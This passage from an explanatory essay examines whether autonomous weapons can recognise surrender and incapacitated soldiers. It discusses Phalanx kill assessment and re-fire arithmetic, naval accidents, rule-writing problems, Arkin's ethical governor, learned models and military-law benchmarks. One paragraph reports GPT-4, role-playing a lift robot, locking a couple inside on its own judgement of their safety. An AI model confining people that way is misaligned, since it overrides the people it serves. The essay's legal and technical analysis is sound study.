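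A convincing test would use video of people surrendering, playing dead, convulsing or reaching for weapons, filmed through smoke and at realistic distances. It would report both kinds of error and compare the machine with human operators watching the same video. It would also include people trying to deceive the machine, because an enemy who learned which posture made the weapon hold fire would adopt that posture.

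### Surrender beacons and electronic emblems

Armies could equip their forces to signal surrender in a form that machines can read, so that an autonomous weapon would not have to interpret human behaviour. Sparrow considered a "surrender beacon", a transmitter that would broadcast an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. He thought it feasible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, much less feasible for every infantryman, and wildly implausible for militias.

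A beacon also solves the problem only if it becomes the sole valid way to surrender to a machine, because otherwise the weapon still has to recognise raised hands and white flags. If it were the only way, a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender to an autonomous weapon. Sparrow left open whether that would be acceptable, but it would be hard to reconcile with Article 41, which does not require a surrendering soldier to have any equipment.

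Hinck and colleagues, most of them at German military institutions, propose a new version of the red cross and the other protective emblems. A painted emblem shows up only in visible light, so a weapon that uses radar or a thermal camera may miss it. They give the example of two British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that differ mainly in a few small markings. The new emblem would combine active signals with markings that several kinds of sensor can detect, and software would be trained to recognise it. The law already allows medical units to use lights, radio signals and radar beacons.

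This is a sensible way to protect an ambulance from a weapon whose users want to spare it. It does much less to protect a fallen rifleman, although Hinck and colleagues cite a drone attack on an apparently injured soldier as one reason for the proposal. The emblem marks medical staff, vehicles and buildings. It does not show whether a combatant beside them is helpless, and being wounded does not entitle him to wear it.

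Forgery is the other difficulty. An army could fit copied emblems to its ammunition lorries, so the proposal includes encryption and authentication. These could expose a crude copy but not a genuine transmitter that soldiers had stolen from an ambulance, and both sides would have to trust whoever issued the codes. A signal also reveals its sender's position, and Hinck and colleagues note that attackers have struck medical facilities even after receiving their coordinates.

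An unconscious man could not switch on a beacon of either kind. A sensor on his body might switch one on when he collapsed, but it would also reveal to the enemy where his unit was and how many of its members were down.

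## Automatic defences that judge whether a target is destroyed

Machines have been judging whether to keep firing since at least 1980, when the US Navy first fitted a warship with the Phalanx gun. Phalanx and similar weapons protect ships and bases from missiles, drones and shells. They only have to establish whether an incoming object can still do damage, not interpret a raised hand or a hidden wound. Engineers call this kill assessment. The US Army Space and Missile Defense Command's fact sheet *Kill Assessment Program* defines it as determining remotely, and in real time, whether an attempt to hit a missile has worked.

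### How Phalanx fires and stops

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, meant for missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Its search radar measures the range, speed, height and heading of nearby objects. The computer discards anything that is moving away, is too slow or too fast, or could no longer turn in time to hit the ship. A second radar with a narrower view tracks the remaining objects, and the gun opens fire at roughly a mile. During the burst the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer adjusts the aim until the rounds meet the target.

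*Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older U.S. Department of Defense fact file, lists "kill assessment and cease fire" as the end of the Phalanx gun's cycle. The gun keeps firing if the target is still a threat; otherwise it can return to searching. The crew decide beforehand whether the gun fires automatically or only recommends firing. The current version also lets operators identify a target visually before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX.

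These public descriptions list kill assessment as a function but don't give the criteria for judging a target destroyed or the error rate. The systems presumably count a target as destroyed when it breaks up, disappears from the radar, or no longer meets the conditions that made it a target.

Phalanx has very little time to do any of this. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before Phalanx reportedly shot it down, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a mile in five seconds, so a person could not usefully approve each burst.

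Stopping promptly also matters because ammunition is limited. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) gives a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine capacity of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of fire.

The next target can be very close behind. In June 2025 the destroyer USS *Thomas Hudner* hit an attack drone with a missile less than a mile away, and the hit revealed a second drone behind it, too near for the ship's missiles. The ship's combat management system selected the 5-inch gun, whose third shot hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026).

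### Shoot, look, shoot

At longer range, defenders use interceptor missiles, which cost between $2 million and $10 million each (Atkinson and Kress, 2025, *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*). At that price, it is worth checking the result of one shot before firing another, a practice missile-defence specialists call "shoot, look, shoot".

If each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target, a defender who launches two at once at each missile lets 9% of missiles through (0.3 × 0.3). If the defender instead launches one, looks, and launches the second only after a miss, 9% still get through, but the average number of interceptors used per missile falls from two to 1.3.

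The order of the salvos also affects how many interceptors the defender uses. With three interceptors and two chances to fire, a defender can launch one first and two more if it misses, or two first and one more if both miss. Either way, 2.7% of missiles get through. Starting with one uses 1.6 interceptors on average, while starting with two uses 2.09, because the defender launches the second before learning whether the first was enough. Atkinson and Kress cite a proof that, against a single threat, the best strategy never makes a salvo smaller than the one before it.

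A defender may not have time to check whether a target has been destroyed. There may be time for only one attempt at stopping a short-range rocket or mortar bomb. *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, by Pryluk, Shima and Golan, presents an algorithm for cases where there is no time to assess the first round of interceptors before launching the second.

Sensors assess a hit partly from the flash and the cloud of debris. The U.S. Army Space and Missile Defense Command lists the signs its analysts study, including how fast the cloud expands, how its brightness changes and which wavelengths it emits. Atkinson and Kress assume that this assessment is always correct for interceptors, reasoning that the physics of such a collision makes errors unlikely. That keeps their model manageable, but the Army had a programme to improve kill assessment, which suggests the assessments were not always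 correct in practice.

The model does allow for errors in judging whether a drone is disabled when the defender uses jamming or directed energy. A jammed drone may fly on normally for a while, so the defender may waste an interceptor on it. This error becomes less likely with time, as the drone veers off course. The model treats a successfully jammed drone as permanently out of action, but a real one might regain its control signal when the jamming stops and become a threat again.

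### What a "destroyed" report is worth

A hypothetical sensor shows how much imperfect assessment matters. Each shot still destroys the target 70% of the time. The sensor reports "destroyed" for 90% of destroyed targets and, wrongly, for 20% of live ones. The model treats every target as either destroyed or live, whereas armies use grades of damage for tanks and ships.

Out of 1,000 missiles, the first shot destroys 700 and leaves 300 live. The sensor reports "destroyed" for 630 of the 700 and for 60 of the 300, or 690 in total. After a "destroyed" report, the chance that the missile is still live is therefore 60 in 690, or about 9%. The sensor reports "not destroyed" for the other 310 missiles, and 240 of them, or about 77%, are live.

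The sensor is right about 87% of the time overall, but neither report is conclusive. The figures also depend on how often the first shot destroys its target. If it did so only 30% of the time, a missile that the same sensor reported as destroyed would have a 34% chance of still being live.

The table compares four ways of defending against one missile, using the original 70% figure.

| Method | Average interceptors used | Missiles that get through |
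|---|---|---|
| One shot | 1 | 30% |
| Two shots at once | 2 | 9% |
| Shoot, look, shoot with a perfect sensor | 1.3 | 9% |
| Shoot, look, shoot with the invented sensor | 1.31 | 13.2% |

The imperfect sensor barely changes the number of interceptors used, but it lets more missiles through because the defender stops firing at the 60 that the sensor wrongly reports as destroyed.

That difference grows in a larger attack. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) defines the defender's goal as a chosen probability that no warhead gets through. Against ten missiles, with enough interceptors for all of them, the chance of stopping every one is 39% with the perfect sensor and 24% with the invented one.

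### When to fire again

A simple rule for the defender is to fire again when the chance that the target is live, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost and danger of another shot. Strictly, the defender should also multiply the harm by 0.7, because the next shot might miss.

Suppose a missile would do $500 million of damage to a ship, an interceptor costs $4 million, and another launch endangers nobody. A second shot would prevent about $271 million of expected damage if the sensor reports "not destroyed", and about $30 million if it reports "destroyed". Both amounts exceed the interceptor's cost, so the ship should fire again in either case.

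On these figures, the ship should stop only when the chance that the missile is live falls to about 1%. A second "destroyed" report would reduce that chance to about 2%, and a third to about 0.5%. These reductions assume that the reports are independent, which is doubtful because whatever misled the sensor the first time could mislead it again.

The sensor becomes much more useful when interceptors are scarce. Suppose the ship has one left, and the sensor reports the first missile destroyed, but an undamaged second missile is following it. Firing at the first would mean losing the chance to stop the second. The last interceptor would prevent $350 million of expected damage if the ship used it on the second missile, but only $30 million if it used it on the first, so the ship should save it for the second.

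The danger of another shot can also outweigh the benefit. Rounds that miss can hit something else, and a target that is already falling may be between the gun and a friendly ship.

### The USS *El Paso* accident

On 11 October 1989 the cargo ship USS *El Paso* and the amphibious assault ship USS *Iwo Jima* took part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, was killed during the exercise, and another sailor was injured. The Navy said at the time that objects fired from the *El Paso*'s Phalanx had struck both men.

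According to a widely repeated account, the gun hit a target drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea. The Navy's statement, as newspapers reported it that week, supports the account of the death and the source of the gunfire but does not mention a second engagement. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II* omits the accident, as does the Command's longer casualty list, whose compilers acknowledge gaps.

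The account is plausible, because a falling drone can still be approaching the ship fast, and a gun that follows it down ends up aimed closer to the level of other ships. If the account is right, the gun treated a disabled target as live, and nothing stopped it from firing towards the *Iwo Jima*. Better kill assessment would have prevented that burst, but a block on firing in that direction would have protected the *Iwo Jima* even if the drone had been live.

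Other Phalanx accidents had different causes. In February 1991 the gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen survived, and The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the cause was human error. In both cases the gun fired at the wrong object from the start, so assessing the damage correctly would not have helped.

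A target's wreckage can still endanger a ship after its defences correctly report the target destroyed. In February 1983 the frigate USS *Antrim* hit a target drone at close range with its Phalanx gun. The wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

### Why the calculation does not work for people

The re-fire rule suits missiles because of some facts about missiles that are easy to overlook. Most of them are false of people:

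- Debris has no rights, so a defender who hits it again wrongs nobody. A helpless person is protected from deliberate attack.
- A live missile is nearly always a threat. A living soldier may be unconscious, badly wounded or trying to surrender, so a sensor that detects life has not detected danger.
- Wasted rounds are cheap compared with a ship. A rifle bullet is cheaper still, but a "wasted" one may have killed a man who was already out of the fight.
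- Engineers can measure how missiles look when they break up. The Army programme used data from gas guns, rocket sleds and flight tests. Nobody can shoot people to collect the equivalent data, and wounded people behave in far more varied ways.
- A missile cannot decide to stop attacking, whereas a soldier can surrender between one shot and the next.

Suppose a weapon applied the invented sensor to 1,000 fallen fighters, of whom 700 were out of the fight and 300 were still dangerous. If it fired after every "not destroyed" report, it would shoot 70 helpless people. With missiles, the same errors would waste 70 interceptors. If the designer valued the lives of nearby soldiers as highly as the ship in the earlier example, the rule could make the weapon fire after "destroyed" reports as well, and it would then shoot all 700 helpless people.

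A designer might try to fix this by counting the loss of the fallen man's life against firing again. The weapon would then fire less often, but it would still fire whenever the expected benefit outweighed his death, and a legal prohibition applies however large the benefit is. The first part of the calculation is still useful, because anyone judging whether a fallen man is dangerous should consider how often the signs are misleading and how likely he was to be dangerous before they appeared.

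The U.S. Navy says that the current version of Phalanx can also engage aircraft, helicopters and small, fast boats, which may have people aboard. After the gun stops a boat, its radar may correctly show that the boat is no longer approaching, but it cannot show whether the people aboard are wounded or whether those in the water have given up fighting. An operator would have to look for them on the camera before firing again.

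## Why the stopping rule is hard to write in advance

An operator who can see a boat's crew on a camera can decide on the spot whether to fire again. If a weapon strikes without an operator, its designer has to make that decision months earlier and write it as a rule a computer can follow.

### A rule and its repairs

Suppose an army wants an armed ground robot to guard a road by itself. Assume, generously, that the robot never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. It has just shot an enemy soldier, and its designer has given it this stopping rule:

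```
after each hit:
    if the target has not moved for 10 seconds:
        stop attacking
    otherwise:
        fire again
```

If a robot must stop shooting once a person has been still for ten seconds, it keeps shooting an unconscious man until the ten seconds have passed. If it holds fire while it counts, a man with a grenade has ten seconds to throw it. In both cases, when the count ends, the robot shoots a man who is convulsing and spares one who is playing dead.

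To stop people from avoiding attack by playing dead, the designer has the robot spare only those with a visible wound. But a wounded man could pick up a rifle beside him once the robot turns away, so the designer adds a condition about weapons. A wounded man could also lie motionless while directing mortar fire by radio, so the designer adds a condition about radios. Finally, the designer adds a condition about comrades who might bring the man another weapon or carry him off to fight again.

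```
after each hit, watch the target for 10 seconds
fire again if any of these is true:
    he moved
    he has no visible wound
    a weapon is within 1 metre of him
    his radio is transmitting
    his comrades are approaching
otherwise stop attacking
```

The robot now spares only a man who is motionless, visibly wounded, unarmed, silent and alone. Soldiers often fall beside their own rifles, so the robot would kill many of the helpless men it meets because of the line about weapons alone. The line about comrades is wrong in principle because it applies the argument from recovery, which holds that a disabled enemy may be attacked because he could recover and fight again.

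The designer can narrow each line, but the robot then starts to spare dangerous men.

| Line in the rule | Helpless man the robot shoots | Narrower version | Dangerous man the robot then spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| He moved | One who is convulsing | His hand moved towards a visible weapon | One reaching for a grenade inside his jacket |
| He has no visible wound | One whom a blast has knocked unconscious | He has no visible wound and dived for cover | One who fell convincingly |
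| A weapon is within 1 metre | One lying unconscious on his rifle | He is gripping a weapon | One who lets go of his rifle until the robot turns away |
| His radio is transmitting | One calling for a medic | Shells land soon after he transmits | One whose first report has not yet reached the guns |
| His comrades are approaching | One whom stretcher-bearers are coming to collect | Attack only the comrades, unless they are medics | One who is feigning a wound while he waits for ammunition |

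Combining the tests does not help much, because someone has to decide what the robot should do for each combination of results. Five yes-or-no tests produce 32 combinations, and ten produce 1,024.

A simpler fix is to reverse the default, so that the robot never fires again at a fallen man unless he commits a hostile act. This rule is much better, and a government could adopt it, since its orders may be stricter than the law. The rule has a military disadvantage, because it protects unhurt soldiers who dive for cover as well as wounded ones, and enemy soldiers would soon learn to dive. The designer would still have to define a hostile act in terms that a machine can detect.

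### Words with unclear edges

Terms like "hostile act" have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on the kinds of task that suit AI, summarises his idea as a "core of settled meaning" with a "penumbra of doubt" around it. A man who has passed out from loss of blood is clearly "incapacitated", but it is doubtful whether the term covers the soldier in Reitz's classroom exercise, who has a thigh wound and a rifle within reach.

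The phrase "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" also has borderline cases. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The American naval handbook, however, lists it as a sign that a warship is surrendering. Whichever meaning a designer programs into a weapon, some army will use the flag to mean the other.

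Lawmakers often choose vague words on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that terms such as "reasonable" let courts decide case by case, and argues that nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. Article 41 leaves a similar discretion to the soldier facing a wounded man. If a robot replaces the soldier, that discretion passes to its designer, who has never seen the man.

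Lawyers would call "stop after ten seconds without movement" a rule, and "stop when a reasonable soldier would see that the enemy is out of the fight" a standard. A rule is easy to apply and check, but it gives wrong answers in cases its author did not foresee. A standard can fit those cases, but it requires a fresh judgement each time, and two careful people may judge differently.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that the choice between a rule and a standard depends on which institutions guard against misreadings. Armies can give soldiers standards because they also train and supervise them, and can court-martial them. Engineers can correct a robot's software after a mistake, but nobody reviews its interpretation of the standard before it fires.

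### Exceptions nobody listed

Even a long list of exceptions may not cover every case in which the rule's wording is unclear. A fallen soldier may be gripping his rifle because he is using it as a crutch, because he has tied a white shirt to it, or because his hand has locked in a spasm. Most soldiers would understand the first two at a glance, even if they had never seen anything like them, because they know what an injured or frightened person is likely to want. The robot needs a line of code for each case, and its designer may discover that one is missing only after the robot has shot someone. The ICRC makes the same point, citing the "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in war.

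Even a complete list of visible facts would leave out intention, which Sparrow considered essential to surrender. In an ICRC example, one soldier lowers his weapon to raise his hands, and another is about to bring his weapon to his shoulder. The two movements could look alike in sensor readings. A designer has to replace intention with an outward sign, which may be missing or faked.

### Assessing every strike before activation

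A soldier can look at the target again just before firing. The ICRC holds that people, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful, so the user of an autonomous weapon must judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. That judgement must cover the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. The ICRC finds a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

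The user of the robot on the road must therefore think about more than the enemy soldiers who may come along, because the robot will foreseeably wound some people without killing them. If it hits five soldiers in the first hour of a twelve-hour night, it may spend the other eleven hours with protected people in front of its gun. Some may wake, crawl or call out, and one may pick up a rifle and become a target again. The stopping rule has to produce a lawful decision for each of them throughout the night.

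A second robot makes this harder. The designer's rule begins "after each hit", but a robot that arrives later has not hit anyone, so it treats a man on the ground with a rifle as a new target. To prevent this, the robots would have to share a record of every hit or test for helplessness before first shots too. The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, particularly in swarms, may amount to a denial of quarter, because the user could expect them to leave no survivors.

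The ICRC's argument is strongest for follow-up attacks on people, because the robot's second burst is aimed at a particular wounded man, which Article 41 forbids. An artillery commander also cannot know the condition of everyone a barrage will hit, and some of those people may have been wounded seconds earlier. But the law does not require the commander to be certain, and he chooses the place and time of the barrage without aiming at a wounded man.

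The ICRC concludes that users should activate autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same until the strike. An enemy tank will normally still be a military objective when the weapon strikes, but a soldier may lose and regain his status as a lawful target several times before then.

### Doubt and thresholds

Instead of relying on lists of signs, the designer could program the robot to estimate the probability that a fallen man is dangerous. The robot would then fire whenever the expected harm from sparing him was greater than the expected harm from shooting him, as in the re-fire calculation for missiles.

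Suppose there is a 10% chance that the man is about to throw a grenade and a 90% chance that he is helpless. If the grenade would kill five soldiers, sparing him would lead to 0.5 soldiers' deaths on average, and shooting him would kill 0.9 helpless men on average, so the robot holds fire. If the grenade would kill eleven soldiers, sparing him would lead to 1.1 deaths on average, so the robot shoots, even though nothing about the man has changed. Article 41 is a flat prohibition that depends on the man's own condition and conduct, so a helpless man does not become a target because more soldiers are standing near him.

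An autonomous weapon can only estimate how likely it is that a man is helpless. Any rule that lets it fire under doubt carries some risk of killing a helpless man, even if nobody has calculated that risk. Soldiers also have a threshold for firing, even if they could not state it. If the law prohibited every such risk, nobody could fire at a fallen enemy unless he was visibly attacking, and few armies read the law that way.

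The reply is correct, but the designer still can't choose a threshold by weighing consequences alone, because an attacker must first try to reduce the doubt. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), a paper on faked evidence in war and in court, notes that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to take all feasible measures to verify the nature of a target. If the robot could safely watch for another minute or look from a different angle, it should do that before anyone relies on its estimate.

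The law sets no numerical threshold for the doubt that remains. The same paper describes the standard as what was reasonable in the circumstances at the time, judged from the position of a commander with the information that was actually or reasonably available. The ICRC asks whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

If a fallen soldier is 60% likely to be helpless, Reitz would treat him as protected, while Montazzoli might still allow an attack. A designer who sets the probability of helplessness at which a weapon must stop attacking is taking a side in their dispute.

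Danger still matters, because it affects what is reasonable. A soldier with half a second to act may rely on weaker evidence than a drone crew who have watched a man for ten minutes. But danger excuses not checking only when there was no time to check, and it does not permit an attack on someone the evidence shows is helpless.

Writing the threshold down also changes what the people responsible know. A soldier who misreads a movement makes a single mistake, but a designer who lets the robot fire whenever the chance that a man is helpless is 30% or less knows in advance that up to 30 of every 100 people it shoots again may be helpless. This foresight alone does not make the weapon unlawful, since armies also know that some of their soldiers will make mistakes, but it does allow a court to ask why the threshold was 30% rather than 10%.

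Armed forces already put some numbers in their orders. Adams describes the non-combatant casualty value, a limit on the expected non-combatant deaths a commander may accept without going to higher authority. In the campaign against Islamic State it could be as low as zero, so the bomber in the invented B-1 example needed the defence secretary's approval to strike. The limit determines who must judge a strike, but a person still has to judge it. The robot could also pass doubtful cases to a person, but then it would no longer be deciding those cases itself.

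### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed software to stop an armed robot from breaking the law of war. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. In his final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) calls the software an artificial "conscience" and hopes that such robots might act more humanely than people under stress.

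The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. It checks each proposal against a set of constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Each constraint has a plain-English description and a logical formula. One forbids an attack if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for each mission go into short-term memory.

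The checks start only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need, and a person has accepted responsibility. They then run in this order:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? People set the threshold before the mission.
2. Would the attack violate any prohibition? If so, the governor blocks it.
3. Do the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack? If not, it holds fire.
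4. Which weapon and firing position would destroy the target with the least harm to others? If even that harm is too great for the target's importance, the governor blocks the attack.

The third check is stricter than the law for soldiers, which permits them to attack a lawful target but doesn't require it. If a target the robot has already identified has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

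Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital and a block of flats. The governor found a bomb release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed people in a nearby taxi.

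Planners can mark a cemetery on a map before a mission, but they cannot mark who will be wounded during it. The governor cannot detect wounds itself, so a person or another system must supply that information. The robot's perception software is supposed to label each target and attach a measure of certainty. Arkin's team stated its assumption that accurate labels would one day be possible.

Even a perfect label of "wounded" would not be enough, because the governor's algorithm treats a wounded target as neutralised, and a wounded man who is still firing is a lawful target. The label would have to be "incapacitated". The governor can enforce the rule well once it has that label, but the perception software would first have to make the difficult judgement that Article 41 requires.

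Arkin also used gun-camera footage from an American Apache helicopter in Iraq as a test case. The crew shoot at a group of men, identify one of them as wounded, and then fire on him again. With "wounded" as an input, the governor would have blocked the last attack. This is an advantage when people know the rule and break it, as Alexander Blackman did in Helmand. But in the footage the crew supplied that input by looking at the man and recognising his condition, which a robot flying alone would have had to do itself.

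Proving the software correct would not fill the gap. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law, suggests that where the law uses open-textured tests such as proportionality, formal methods can check the structure of an analysis, including whether it covers every required factor in the right order. Engineers could prove this way that the robot always checks the label before it fires, but not that the label is true.

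It is unclear whether the governor was ever close to military use. Communications of the ACM reported that nobody could say when the Defense Department intended to adopt it, "if ever".

### Rules that a machine learns

A designer today might train a model on thousands of videos of fallen soldiers, each labelled "protected" or "may be attacked", instead of writing a list of constraints. The model might well learn to recognise a rifle used as a crutch without any code written for that case.

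But people have to choose the labels. If half the lawyers label the man with the thigh wound as protected and half do not, the model learns from conflicting labels or from the side the designer prefers. A paper by He and colleagues describes this problem in the training of chatbots. Developers write principles in ordinary language, a model judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and the developers use those judgements to train the final system. Any ambiguity in the principles, or in how the judging model applies them, passes into the training.

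He and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people. After hearing about a virus lockdown, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later applied the same laws with a different interpretation of harm and let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm.

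Developers can reduce such disagreement by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the judging models how to interpret them. He et al. found that both methods made a panel of models significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. This would help a designer find the vague parts of a stopping rule, but the models could still agree on an unlawful answer.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure how ambiguous a rule is. They ask a varied group of people, or models playing those people, whether the rule permits the action in each of several difficult cases. If the share answering yes in a case is *x*, its disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the rule's score is the average over all the cases. If five of ten lawyers think a rule permits an attack on the man with the thigh wound,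 that case scores 1, the maximum. If nine think so, it scores 0.36.

This method is useful partly because it does not depend on how precise a rule sounds. Dong and colleagues tested it on policies written to sound decisive but divide readers, and on others written to sound vague but get readers to agree. It told the two kinds apart, which a language model failed to do when asked to rate the ambiguity directly. They also cite Clifford and others, who found that different systems applying the same written principles to the same material agreed only 73% of the time. However, the score does not detect rules that are clear but wrong. The ten-second rule would score close to zero because everyone would agree on how to apply it.

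Another approach is to give a general language model the law and the facts and ask it to decide. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0% for compliance with the law of war, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a device in the field, scored 31.0%. The gap matters because a weapon that has lost its data link can use only the model it carries. Newer models may do better at both sizes.

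These scores are little evidence of whether a model knows when to stop. *WARBENCH* sorts violations into disproportionate force, attacks on protected sites, indiscriminate attacks on civilians, restricted weapons and a small miscellaneous group, but has no separate category for people who are hors de combat. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), another benchmark for language models, tests how well they follow core targeting rules and how much civilian harm they tolerate. A model that holds fire may also have read in the scenario that a man is unconscious, which is the same help Arkin's governor received.

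A designer could build a test specifically for fallen soldiers, but its cases would miss the same situations as a list of exceptions. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 test cases, the designer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%, and only for fighting that resembles the test. The test will also go out of date as enemy soldiers learn what makes the robot hold fire.

Learned models are also hard to reconcile with the duty to assess every strike before activation. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate if it keeps learning after activation in ways its user cannot foresee. A designer can avoid this by freezing the model beforehand, but the user must still understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. Anyone who reads the ten-second rule can predict that the robot will shoot a man who is convulsing. A trained model might shoot far fewer convulsing men,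 but its user may be unable to predict which ones it will shoot.

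## Arguments over leaving the judgement to a machine

If a trained model shot fewer helpless people than soldiers do, an army might want to use it even though nobody could predict which ones it would shoot. Critics of autonomous weapons think the army should still refuse. Applied to a disabled person, their argument runs as follows:

1. Deciding whether to attack a disabled person again requires contextual judgement.
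2. Machines lack that judgement.
3. Using a weapon that lacks it will lead to unlawful killings.
4. So armies should not use such weapons against people.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that an army should not use a weapon if doing so will lead to unlawful killings. Taken literally, the premise would rule out soldiers too, so anyone making the argument has to compare machines with people.

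*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) quotes the ICRC's position that armies should not use autonomous weapons to target people at all. The ICRC reasons that protecting those who are hors de combat requires difficult legal assessments of conduct, intent and causes, and that humans must make them in the context of a specific attack.

### Whether the decision requires judgement

Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, argue that recognising surrender does not require sensitivity to context, because a weapon only has to recognise acts that clearly express an intention to surrender, such as raising both hands. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees, and adds that a man who makes the usual gestures of putting down his rifle and raising his hands has also given up most of his power to do harm, whatever he is thinking.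 This is a good answer to Sparrow's worry about reading intentions, at least when the surrender is not a trick.

Trabucco and Heller direct their point against Umbrello and Wood, who hold that hors de combat status depends on what each side can do to the other. But Umbrello and Wood wrote mainly about people who are incapacitated or in the enemy's power, not about surrender, so the reply doesn't address most of their argument. It also overstates their conclusion. They wanted commanders to keep control of how autonomous weapons choose targets, not to stop using the weapons.

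An unconscious man makes no gestures for a weapon to recognise. Trabucco and Heller would also protect him by letting the weapon attack only people who are unquestionably lawful targets. It would then hold fire against anyone on the ground unless he was plainly fighting. They overstate the case when they say this would essentially guarantee that the weapon complied with the law, because a man can be an unquestionable target when the weapon aims and helpless once the first bullet hits him. The weapon would also still need to recognise when someone was plainly fighting, although that is easier than recognising incapacity.

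### Whether machines lack it and people have it

Trabucco and Heller think the debate has paid too little attention to how badly people perform. Noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and fear impair soldiers' decisions. Experiments have found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In Afghanistan, American soldiers fired on a group of women and girls who were cutting grass with sickles, killing one and injuring four. The soldiers had inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area and mistaken the sickles for guns. They also took the group for men, because the women had removed their headscarves to carry the grass.

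A machine does not get tired or frightened, and carrying a gun does not change what its camera records. Trabucco and Heller add that a machine will not assume that people are fighters just because it is in a combat area. This claim is less certain, because a model trained mostly on footage of armed fighters may classify unclear figures as armed fighters too.

Their evidence about machines also has little to do with wounded people. They cite a security scanner that identifies the weapon a person carries through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. But a fallen man's weapon is often in plain view beside him, so finding it is rarely the difficulty. They accept that machine judgement lags behind human judgement and call their own comparison impressionistic.

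They propose a better method, in which researchers would list the mental tasks that a legal rule requires and measure how well soldiers and machines perform each. Their worked examples are a parked civilian lorry and the women cutting grass. For a fallen fighter, the tasks would include noticing that a bullet has hit him, judging whether he can still defend himself, and telling a hostile movement from a spasm. Until someone measures these, the claims that machines lack the necessary judgement and that frightened soldiers have it are both plausible but unproven.

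### Wood's argument about who has the legal duty

Nathan Wood, who wrote the 2021 paper with Umbrello, objects to inferring from a weapon's limitations that its use will lead to unlawful killings. Critics often say that autonomous weapons cannot satisfy the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the lawful ones. Wood replies that the principle binds the people fighting, not their equipment. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, and the law does not require it to. The question is whether a particular use is lawful, given what the user knows about the weapon's faults.

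In one of Wood's examples, between five and ten civilians work in an enemy command centre that is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress. The attacker expects the drone to kill every soldier, and also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker would have to choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians. He does not count the drone's mistakes as separate attacks on civilians, because in his view a machine cannot attack anyone and only carries out a process that a person has started.

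Wood concedes more about people who are hors de combat, saying that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or limit the weapon to firing only at people who are clearly not incapacitated. He adds in a footnote that the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He concludes that every autonomous weapon arguably needs at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless its users deploy it so that the problem cannot arise, for example for a single strike after which it cannot kill the people it has wounded.

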